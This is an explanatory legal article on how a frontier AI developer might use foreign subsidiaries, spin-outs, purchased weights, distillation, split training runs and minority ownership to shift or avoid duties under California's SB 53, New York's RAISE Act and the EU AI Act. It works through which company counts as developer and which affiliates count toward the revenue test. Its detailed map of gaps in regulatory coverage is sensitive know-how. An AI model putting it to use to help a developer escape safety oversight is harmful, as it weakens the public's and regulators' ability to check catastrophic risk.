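# Foreign subsidiaries and corporate restructuring as routes around frontier AI licensing

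## What frontier AI laws regulate and how a company can divide itself

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on the same subject. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws. Each law needs a rule for whom it binds. It may apply to whoever trained the model, to companies above a certain revenue, or to anyone who sells the model in a given market. Each such criterion is a coverage test, and a company that meets a law's coverage tests is a covered developer.

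A large AI developer is usually a group of companies. The group can have a foreign subsidiary train its models, move the training business into a new company, or bring its parent company under another country's law. If a law's test for which companies it covers depends on a fact that such a change alters, the law's duties may apply to a different company or to none. The result depends on how the legislature worded each test.

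### Parents, subsidiaries and new companies

Company law treats each company as a legal person separate from its owners. A company owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, even when another company holds all of its shares. Statutes use this idea when they place duties on a "person". The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's frontier AI law, defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, limited liability companies and any "group of persons acting in concert". Without wording like that last phrase, a duty that falls on one company in a group does not automatically fall on the others.

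Suppose that a company, P, has an office in San Francisco and revenue of $2 billion a year. P is incorporated in Delaware, which means it was created by registering under Delaware's company law. A company need not do any business where it is incorporated. P owns all the shares of S, a company incorporated in Singapore. Because P controls S, P is the parent and S is its subsidiary. They are also affiliates, a broader term for companies when one controls the other or the same person or company controls both. If P had another subsidiary, it and S would also be affiliates, even if neither owned any part of the other.

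P could have S train its next model. S would sign the contract with the data centre, employ or borrow the engineers, and own the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. P would pay for the work and perhaps sell the result. This arrangement would be ordinary, since corporate groups routinely place research, intellectual property and sales in separate subsidiaries.

In a spin-out, P sets up a new company, N, and transfers its model-training business to N, including the staff, weights and computing contracts. P may keep N's shares, which makes N another subsidiary. It may instead give the shares to its own shareholders, so that at first the same people own both companies but neither company controls the other. Or it may sell the shares to outsiders. These arrangements can look alike from outside, but they differ in who controls N afterwards, which is what matters for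 an affiliate test.

P could also change its country of incorporation. Some places let a company transfer its registration and keep its legal identity. A more common method is to create a foreign company and have P's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in it, which makes it P's parent. P's office, engineers and customers can all stay where they are.

### The three laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report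 when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the Office summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, by default every three months. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

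New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The duties to publish a framework and transparency reports are nearly the same as California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and they report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement about their business and ownership and pay a share of the office's costs. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In November 2026 she announced a dedicated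 unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU AI Act is much broader than the two American laws, and only its chapter on general-purpose AI models resembles them. It binds providers, roughly the companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires them to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the model adversarially, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the training-compute threshold for this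 class as 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of the American threshold. A provider may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

These European duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a provider with P's revenue, the maximum fine would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

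### Disclosure duties and licences

None of these laws creates a licensing system in the strict sense, which would forbid an activity until a government approved it, as with new medicines. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the same day it releases the model, and no official has to read the report first. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as a very light-touch approach centred on transparency. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and to disclose the evidence behind them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) observes that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

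The RAISE Act comes closest to requiring a licence. It prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers meet this requirement by filing the statement and making a payment. The Act does not provide for the office to examine the model and refuse it, so the scheme is better described as registration. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but does not need its consent to release the model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can investigate by demanding documents and obtaining access to a model for evaluation, and it can require corrective measures.

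The coverage tests of these laws still matter for licensing, because any licensing law, including those proposed in Congress in 2026, also has to define who must apply, and legislatures tend to reuse existing definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the California and New York laws with Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, and found that all four define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" in largely the same way. California could impose heavier duties without a new definition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. On 18 November, he announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*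 (Governor of California, 2026). If the legislature applied such standards to large frontier developers as SB 53 now defines them, any gap in that definition would carry over to the new rules.

Licensing would change a company's incentive to restructure. A company that avoids a disclosure law saves some publishing, some reporting and the risk of a modest fine. P would probably not move its engineers to Singapore for that, since California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.05% of P's yearly revenue. A licensing authority could refuse or delay a model on which P had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and a restructuring that costs too much today might then be worth the expense.

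### The coverage tests

The table sets out seven facts that a law might use to decide whether a company or its model falls under it.

| Coverage test | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the trainer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the company must also place the model on the market |
| Group size | Yes, for the heavier duties | Yes, for the heavier duties | No; turnover affects only the maximum fine |
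| Place of incorporation | No | No | No |
| Doing business in the territory | No | No; the test concerns where the model is, not the company | No |
| Training location | No | Yes, as one of several alternatives | No |
| Ownership of the computers | No | No | No |
| Market placement | No; release triggers a report but does not decide who is covered | Yes, as an alternative: deployment or operation in New York | Yes |

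All three laws also include a test based on the computation used to train a model. The table omits this test because it concerns the model, and transferring a model trained with 10^26 operations to another company doesn't change that figure.

As the incorporation row shows, none of the three laws depends on where a company is incorporated. Article 2 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers providers whether they are established in the Union or in a third country. SB 53's definitions contain no geographical condition, not even a link to California, so any limit on its reach has to come from outside the statute. Only giving P a foreign parent would therefore change none of the facts in the table that these laws use. Having S train the model, or moving the business to N, changes who trains the model, which all three laws do use.

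The laws also differ in how they assign their heavier duties. California and New York base them on the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, which a spin-out can change. The EU bases them on the model's capabilities and the computation used to train it, which do not depend on how the company is organized. P might therefore find a structure that lightened its duties in California and New York but not in the EU.

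California's tests for who is covered may change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. This matters for restructuring because outsiders can often find out who sells a model but may struggle to establish which company in a private group trained it.

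### Lawful structuring, concealment and partial escape

Arranging a business so that a law does not apply to it is generally legal, provided that the arrangement is real. If S's own staff plan and run a training job under S's own contracts, S trained the model, and P may say so. If P's engineers in San Francisco design the model and run the job while the paperwork names S, P is concealing its role and still meets whatever test it met before. Many arrangements would fall between these two, with S signing the contracts and P making the decisions, and the outcome would then depend on the wording of the test. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. This would help the Attorney General challenge a merely formal division of labour, but courts could not use it to supply a test that the legislature left out.

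The laws contain some tools against concealment. In New York, a privately held developer's disclosure statement must list everyone who has held a stake of 5% or more in the past five years, and the developer must renew the statement whenever the frontier model changes owners. A transfer of weights from P to N would therefore require a new filing. However, the specific penalty for false information in the statement is weak, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The EU can fine providers for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. SB 53 doesn't require an ownership filing, but it protects employees responsible for safety risks who report a violation to the Attorney General, and those employees may well know who really ran the training.

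A restructuring can also free a company from only some of SB 53's duties. A company escapes the law altogether only if it is not a frontier developer, meaning it has neither trained a frontier model nor initiated the training of one. It can escape just the heavier duties by keeping its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, at or below $500 million. Suppose N trains frontier models, has no affiliates and has annual revenue of $300 million. It must still publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It no longer needs a frontier AI framework or has to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

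N would also face fewer penalties, because the civil penalties in SB 53 and the main penalty clause of the RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but neither statute sets a fine for it. In California, its safety staff could still sue over retaliation, because the whistleblower provisions cover frontier developers of any size.

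## Who trained the model, and on whose computers

Every duty in SB 53 depends on the definition of a frontier developer. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, defines one as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The same person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the 10^26-operation threshold.

S, the Singapore subsidiary, meets this definition if it trains such a model. The definition has no geographical condition, although the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes SB 53 as applying to training in California. S would also count as a large frontier developer, because the revenue test adds P's $2 billion to S's own revenue. Moving the training to S therefore does not take the model outside the law. But it could leave S as the only company with duties, and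 S might have no staff, property or customers in California for the Attorney General to pursue. The group gains from the move only if P, which has the San Francisco office and sells the model, is not also a frontier developer.

### The wording of the definition

SB 53 does not define "person", but the word clearly includes companies, since the statute describes affiliates as persons that control one another or share a controller. That description also treats a parent and its subsidiary as two persons. The revenue test adds affiliates' revenue together, but the definition of a frontier developer does not count affiliates together, so a parent does not become a frontier developer merely by owning a subsidiary that is one.

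The words "has trained" have no starting date and no expiry. A company that has trained one qualifying model remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller, or if it sells the weights and closes its training business. For an established developer, this largely defeats the purpose of handing future training to a subsidiary. If P trained a qualifying model before it set up S, P is still a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys "a new frontier model", whether or not P trained that model. Some other duties are narrower. The safety framework must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and incident reports concern "its frontier models", so P could argue that a model S trained and owns is not one of P's.

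For a parent with no qualifying model in its past, the result depends on "initiated", which SB 53 does not define either. The legislature may have included the word only to cover a company in the middle of a training run. The second half of the definition supports this view, since "has used" fits a finished run and "intends to use" fits an unfinished one. Without such wording, a company could train for months and have no duties under SB 53 until the run passed 10^26 operations. But "initiate" can also mean "cause to begin", and a company that orders another to train a model has done that. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favours the wider meaning.

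Even under the wider meaning, P must itself have used the computing power or intend to use it. If P pays for the data centre and decides what runs there, it is reasonable to say that P uses it through S. The argument is much weaker if S pays from its own funds and makes its own decisions. The EU AI Act avoids this difficulty because its definition of a provider expressly includes a company that has a model developed for it.

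"Intends to use" makes a company's plans part of the test. A company that starts a run planned for 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. A company that plans 0.9×10^26 and later decides to continue becomes one only when its plan changes, so it has a reason to approve computation in small steps. Budgets and data-centre contracts might show that it intended the larger run all along, but outsiders rarely see those. A test of intention is therefore hard for outsiders to verify, and outside verifiability is one of the criteria for the state's yearly review of the definitions. The test does better on another criterion from the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it.

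The final New York text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, keeps the whole Californian definition, including "initiated the training of". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions only a person who "has trained" a model, which makes the law look narrower than it is. Because the New York definition of "person" includes groups acting in concert, P and S arguably count as a single person that has trained the model if they work together on a training run. The Attorney General would then not have to prove which of them trained it. However, the Act doesn't specify which member of such a group must file the documents or pay the penalty.

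### Subsidiaries, contractors and purchased weights

Suppose that P has never trained a qualifying model. It gives S the code, sets the budget and tells S when to start. S's staff run the job under S's contracts, so S has trained the model. P has a weak case that it did not initiate the training, because it chose the project and supplied the means, and S would not have begun without it. P's best argument would rely on the narrow meaning of "initiated", which covers only a company that starts its own run. A court that accepted this would let any parent avoid the definition by sending a subsidiary a written order, which is hard to reconcile with a liberal construction.

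The position changes if S's directors choose to train a model, S's researchers design it, and P learns of the plan as a shareholder would. P then has neither trained the model nor initiated its training, and appointing S's directors would not by itself change that. But this independence is hard to achieve, because a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a new subsidiary with no customers has to get the money from its parent. If P's board approves the payment knowing what it is for, P has taken part in the decision to begin training. S would look more independent if it had outside investors or its own revenue, but P would then have less control over a model its business relies on.

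The same issue arises without common ownership if P hires C, a specialist company, to run a training job to P's specification. Companies always act through other people, and P could be said to have trained the model through C. "Initiated" fits P even better, because P ordered the work. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "developer" more narrowly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer was a person that "performs the initial training" of a model. Under that wording, P could have argued more easily that only C was the developer.

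Read literally, SB 53 means that C has trained a frontier model too and remains a frontier developer after the contract ends. When C hands over the weights for P to use, it makes the model available to a third party and so must publish a transparency report. C would not have that duty if P took the weights mainly to continue developing or evaluating the model, because the statute does not treat such a transfer as deployment.

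P could also buy finished weights. If S or an unrelated company completed the model before P had any part in it, P neither trained the model nor initiated its training. If P signs the contract before the run and its payments finance the run, the deal is a commission even if the parties call it a sale. Buying the model after the run is the clearest way for a company with no earlier qualifying model to stay outside the definition. P would still have to leave the model largely as it was, because further training could itself make P a frontier developer.

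### Who owes the transparency report

If P initiated the training, or has an earlier qualifying model of its own, it must publish a report when it offers S's model to customers in California. The case is harder if P bought the finished weights from S and has no earlier qualifying model. P is then not a frontier developer and need not publish anything. S is a frontier developer, but it must publish only if it has deployed the model, which means making it available to "a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

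SB 53 does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether an affiliate is one. Two points suggest that it is. P and S are separate legal persons, and the legislature defined "affiliate" for the revenue test but did not exclude affiliates from the definition of deployment. On the other hand, the statute treats internal use separately from deployment and has large developers report on it confidentially. Moving a model from a research subsidiary to a sister company looks more like internal use. If every such transfer were a deployment, a group might have to publish a report on a model before it had decided to release it.

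S probably owes a report whether or not P counts as a third party. If P is a third party, S deploys the model when it gives P the weights to use. If P is part of the same organization, S makes the model available to third parties when P's customers gain access, because S supplied it for that purpose. Nobody would owe a report if P were part of the organization when it received the weights but a third party when it sold access, but a court would have little reason to accept both descriptions.

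The offshore structure thus mainly changes which company must publish. A report from S would contain the same information as one from P, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, because the group's revenue makes S a large developer. But if S published nothing, P could keep selling the model in California and maintain that only S had violated the law. SB 1047 would have dealt with this more directly by requiring courts to disregard corporate formalities where affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability.

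New York's Act also has a $1,000-a-day penalty clause that might reach P. The clause applies to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without the required disclosure statement. Unlike the duty to file, it is not expressly limited to large frontier developers. The state could argue that P is liable for operating S's model if S has not filed. P would reply that the clause punishes only failures to file "as required by this section", that the section requires nothing of P, and that the Act never defines a "large frontier model".

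### Counting computation across companies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply the same computing threshold to a model and to its developer. A model meets the threshold if its original training run and any later material modifications together use more than 10^26 operations. Those modifications include fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs. A developer meets the threshold only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

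The two counts can give different results. Suppose company A trains a model with 0.8×10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no connection with A, downloads them and adds 0.4×10^26 operations of reinforcement learning. The resulting model took 1.2×10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. A is not a frontier developer, because it used only 0.8×10^26 operations and did not plan to use more. B performed only 0.4×10^26 itself, so it is a frontier developer only if the operations that went into A's model also count toward its total.

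A's original training run arguably counts in deciding whether B is a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original training run regardless of who carried it out. But the definition concerns computing power that "the person has used", and B did not use A's computing power. The table applies both interpretations to three versions of the example.

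| Operations in A's model | Operations B adds | Total | Is B a frontier developer, counting only its own operations? | Is B one if it inherits A's operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8×10^26 | 0.4×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | No | Yes |
| 1.5×10^26 | 10^22 | 1.5001×10^26 | No | Yes |
| 0.8×10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | 1.9×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The best reason to count only B's own operations is the example in which B adds 10^22, perhaps to adapt a downloaded model for legal documents. That is a ten-thousandth of the threshold, but counting A's operations too would make B a frontier developer if the change was material. The legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and this would burden one. But if only B's own operations count, the model with 1.2×10^26 operations is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody would have to issue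 a transparency report on it.

A corporate group would find this gap harder to use than two unrelated companies would. P could have S perform the first 0.8×10^26 operations and then add 0.4×10^26 itself, and SB 53 has no rule that combines affiliates' computation as it combines their revenue. But if P planned both stages, it initiated the training of a model on which it intended to use 1.2×10^26 operations in total. In New York, P and S would also be acting in concert. The split works better without a common plan, but then it is hardly a restructuring. A spin-out falls in between. If P sells its half-trained model to an independent company, N, and N later decides to continue training it, the outcome could depend on whether the sale contract provided for the second stage.

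SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which would have settled some of these cases. Under the June 2024 version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations produced a new covered model and became its developer. B's 0.4×10^26 operations, or 4×10^25, would have been enough, but A's model, trained with 0.8×10^26, was not a covered model. The clause would therefore not have applied to B in the original example, but it would have if B had started from a model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations. The EU has its own rule for companies that modify another company's model.

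### Distillation

A developer can also pass on much of a large model's ability without copying its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher" model. The student has its own weights and its own training run. If training the teacher took 1.5×10^26 operations and training the student took 2×10^25, the student falls well below the threshold. SB 53 counts changes that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model", but a student trained from scratch is not obviously a modified version of its teacher.

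The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered this case. According to A&O Shearman, it defined frontier models to include any model distilled from a larger frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The final text has no such provision. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the text with California's and kept several of New York's other provisions.

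The first text also had a weakness, because its duties fell only on "large developers", defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that spent $6 million on distilling a student model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. Under that definition, the clause would have covered the smaller models of companies that already had large ones, but not the models of a separate company that only distilled.

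Under current laws, a group could have S train the teacher and never release it, while P trains and sells the student. S would still be a large frontier developer, so it would have to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the teacher. But the public would get no transparency report on the student, and P would not be a frontier developer unless it had initiated the teacher's training or had another qualifying model.

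Whether S must publish a report on the teacher also depends on how P gets the answers. If S lets P query the teacher directly, and P counts as a third party, S has made the teacher available for use and must publish. The development exception would probably not help, since it covers access for developing "the frontier model", which is the teacher, not the student. If S queries the teacher itself and sends P only a file of answers, it has shared text, not a model.

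### Models below the threshold

A developer may not need any of these arrangements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

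SB 53 counts the later stages of training, so the figure would be less relevant to the law if it left them out. A LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although some were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

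Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer, because Kaplan wrote about most models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that several of its Opus models had used less. Because the definition uses the words "has trained", one qualifying model would keep Anthropic within it, however many smaller models the company released afterward.

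SB 53's requirements for transparency reports, risk frameworks and incident reports apply only to frontier models. If a frontier developer releases a model trained with 0.9×10^26 operations, which is below the threshold, it need not publish a transparency report on the model or include it in its framework. The statute encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models. A company that has only ever trained models below the threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever those models can do.

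A fixed threshold can also cover one model but not another that is equally capable. If one developer needs 1.2×10^26 operations to train a model and a more efficient rival needs 0.9×10^26 for an equally good one, only the less efficient developer has to report. For a company near the threshold, improving its algorithms is a much simpler way to avoid reporting than setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because it saves money and leaves nothing to conceal. A licensing law that used the same figure would have the same gap.

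The California legislature knew it was leaving smaller models out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Another change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its thresholds from 2027. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

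That legislation could drop the compute threshold for some duties. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November 2026 include state baseline standards for all AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice. If the baseline standards applied regardless of training compute, a developer could not escape them through efficiency, distillation or splitting up the training run. The law would still need a rule for which company in a group counts as the developer.

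### Owners and operators of the computers

Neither California nor New York requires a frontier developer to own the computers it uses. A company uses computing power whether it owns the chips, rents them from a cloud provider or borrows them from an affiliate. S would therefore be a frontier developer even if P owned every machine in the data centre. P's ownership would help to show that P initiated the training, but ownership alone would not make P a developer, just as it would not make a cloud provider the developer of its customers' models.

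This is largely because the owner of a data centre usually can't carry out SB 53's duties for a tenant's model. The law requires developers to describe a model's intended uses, assess its catastrophic risks and report when it deceives them or escapes their control. Governor Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated the computers, a year before he signed SB 53. The new law kept the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, but none of its duties for private cluster operators.

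SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest cluster that met this definition would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of capacity, the same work would take about 29 days.

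The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. The operator had to identify the customer, ask its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It also had to record the internet addresses the customer used to access the cluster, with dates and times. It had to keep its records for seven years, and the Attorney General or a new Frontier Model Division could demand them. The operator also had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train a covered model.

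These records would have helped the state determine whether P or S trained the model, and the developer's duties still fell on whichever company did. If S claimed to have run the training from Singapore while the operator's records showed constant access from P's office in San Francisco, the state would have had reason to doubt the claim. SB 53 provides no comparable source outside the corporate group, so the Attorney General would depend more on employees and the companies' own documents.

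SB 1047 placed the duties on the cluster's operator, who is not always its owner. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the cluster and deal with customers. If the duties fell on the owner, the law would have to specify which one, and a corporate group could respond by selling the chips to a leasing company and renting them back without changing how its engineers work. Operation is harder to separate from training, because somebody has to give customers access and keep the machines working.

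A test based on who owns or operates the data centre would catch some structures that the present definitions handle poorly. If S trained its models in a Californian data centre, the state could impose duties on the company that owned or ran it without first deciding whether P had initiated the training. Two companies that split a training run might be detected if both used the same cluster. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so outsiders could check who owed the duties more easily than they can check who made a decision inside a private group.

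But the test would not cover S if it rented machines in Singapore from a company with no connection to California. It would also not cover training on hardware below the limit. A cluster with half the capacity in SB 1047's definition, running at 40% utilization, could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days, and the bill would have placed no duties on its operator. A developer could also spread a run over several smaller clusters, though training would be somewhat slower.

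Anthropic's disclosure creates another difficulty because a duty that begins at 10^26 operations does not apply to customers who need fewer. backslashN makes a similar point about proposed international agreements to slow AI development by monitoring large clusters. If frontier models need less computation than the agreements' designers assumed, developers could train dangerous models on hardware that nobody monitors. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. He estimated that, even with the latest improvements in efficiency, a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations, and one at the level of its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more.

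## Group size, common control and spun-out companies

A company that has trained a frontier model cannot easily stop being a frontier developer, but it may be able to stop being a large frontier developer. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53's $500 million test counts the gross revenues of a developer "together with its affiliates collectively", and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same words. A group might therefore try to shrink the company that trains its models without changing the models.

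### Adding up a group's revenue

The test counts revenue from any country, so P's $2 billion makes S, the Singapore subsidiary, a large developer. An affiliate is any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. The definition doesn't mention location, and it covers control through intermediaries, so P would still control S indirectly if it placed a Luxembourg holding company between them. The group gets smaller only if control of the developer changes, so moving the training abroad or lengthening the chain of ownership doesn't shrink it.

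Revenue from any kind of business counts. *More on SB 53*, a Substack essay written before the bill passed, criticizes the threshold for having no link to AI, and cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. They include banks, hospital systems and retailers. A supermarket group that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. So would a laboratory with no sales of its own if the same owner controlled both it and the supermarkets.

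SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether payments between companies in the same group count. If a parent earns $350 million from customers and pays its subsidiary $200 million to train models, the two companies' separate accounts show total revenues of $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which leave out sales within the group, show $350 million. The word "collectively" suggests the lower figure, while "gross" could support the higher one. The difference matters only to groups near the threshold.

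### What counts as control

Neither law defines "control". Courts would probably borrow a meaning from elsewhere, and the candidates differ in ways that decide whether a spin-out works.

California's company law gives "control" two meanings (Justia, *CA Corp Code § 160*, 2023). It generally means the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, but for three named sections of the code it means owning more than 50% of the voting power. Since the legislature confined the majority rule to those sections, the general meaning is the better guide to SB 53. A federal securities rule (GPO, 2014) supports this reading. It defines "affiliate" in almost the same words as SB 53, and control as the power to direct management and policies through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise".

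Under that broad meaning, no single ownership percentage determines control. Securities Law Blog's *Rule 144* (2025) quotes a letter in which Securities and Exchange Commission staff treat a person's position as an officer, director or 10% shareholder as one fact among others. Family, business and even social ties can count too. Cal Corporate Law's *40% Is Less Than A Majority But Can It Be "Control"?* (2014) describes a case in which a California appeal court let a claim of common control proceed on the allegation that one defendant controlled about 40% of the stock. The court found the plaintiffs' allegations sufficient but did not decide that 40% amounts to control.

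Other rules set percentages for control. California's *Financial Code section 31038*, published by Public.Law, treats the power to vote 35% of any class of a company's voting shares as control. The US arms-export rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 22. Foreign Relations § 22.120.40 Affiliate* presumes control at 25% if nobody else holds as much, although the shareholder can rebut the presumption. Neither percentage applies under SB 53, but the Attorney General could cite both as evidence that a minority stake can be enough for control.

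### Three ways to set up N

Suppose P moves its training business into a new company, N. N earns $300 million a year, all of it from P, and P still earns $2 billion a year from customers. Two founders hold 30% and 25% of P's votes, and many small investors hold the rest.

If P keeps all of N's shares, the two are affiliates under any definition. Their combined revenue is $2.3 billion, or $2 billion excluding payments between them, so N is a large frontier developer.

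P could instead distribute N's shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The same managers run both companies, and N gives P an exclusive licence to sell its models. Neither company owns any of the other, so they are affiliates only if somebody controls both. The two founders together hold 55% of the votes in each. If they have agreed to vote together, a court applying the broad meaning would probably find common control. The case for common control is stronger in New York, where "person" includes a group acting in concert, so the founders could count as one person controlling both companies.

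Without the founders, the answer is much less clear. If P were a public company with no shareholder above 5%, the same people would own P and N, but no organized group of them would control either. The shared managers would then be the best evidence of common control, and existing rules conflict on whether that is enough. Under a federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, a president or chief executive has control of an organization. Under the provision in California's Financial Code, however, nobody controls a company solely by being its director, officer or employee.

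The exclusive licence makes N dependent on P's payments, but a company can depend on a customer that does not direct it. A clause requiring P's approval of N's budget or next training run would come much closer to control.

In the remaining arrangement, P keeps 40% of N, appoints two of its five directors and signs a contract for N to supply it with models. P has a minority of the votes and of the board, so whether it can direct N depends largely on who owns the other 60%. If those shares belong to hundreds of investors and shareholders cast only 75% of the possible votes, P's 40% is a majority of the votes cast. The supply contract would probably not help the Attorney General much, because the Financial Code's definition excludes ordinary commercial contracts for goods or non-management services.

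If one investment fund holds the whole 60%, the fund controls N, and P probably does not. But the fund's other companies then become N's affiliates. If the fund also controls a retailer with $3 billion in sales, N would count as large again, so P would need to choose its buyer carefully.

| Meaning of control | P owns all of N | P's shareholders own N | P owns 40% of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes | Affiliates | Only if the founders count as a group | Not affiliates |
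| Power to direct management | Affiliates | Likely if the founders act together; otherwise uncertain | Uncertain; depends on the other owners |
| 35% of votes, or power to direct management | Affiliates | Likely if the founders act together; otherwise uncertain | Affiliates |
| Presumption at 25% of votes | Affiliates | Presumed, because one founder is the largest holder of both, with 30% | Presumed, unless another holder has 40% or more |

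P can be most confident of the result if it sells N to unconnected investors who control no other large business. P then loses control over the models it sells and has to rely on the licence or supply contract for protection. The more decisions the contract leaves to P, the weaker the claim that N is independent.

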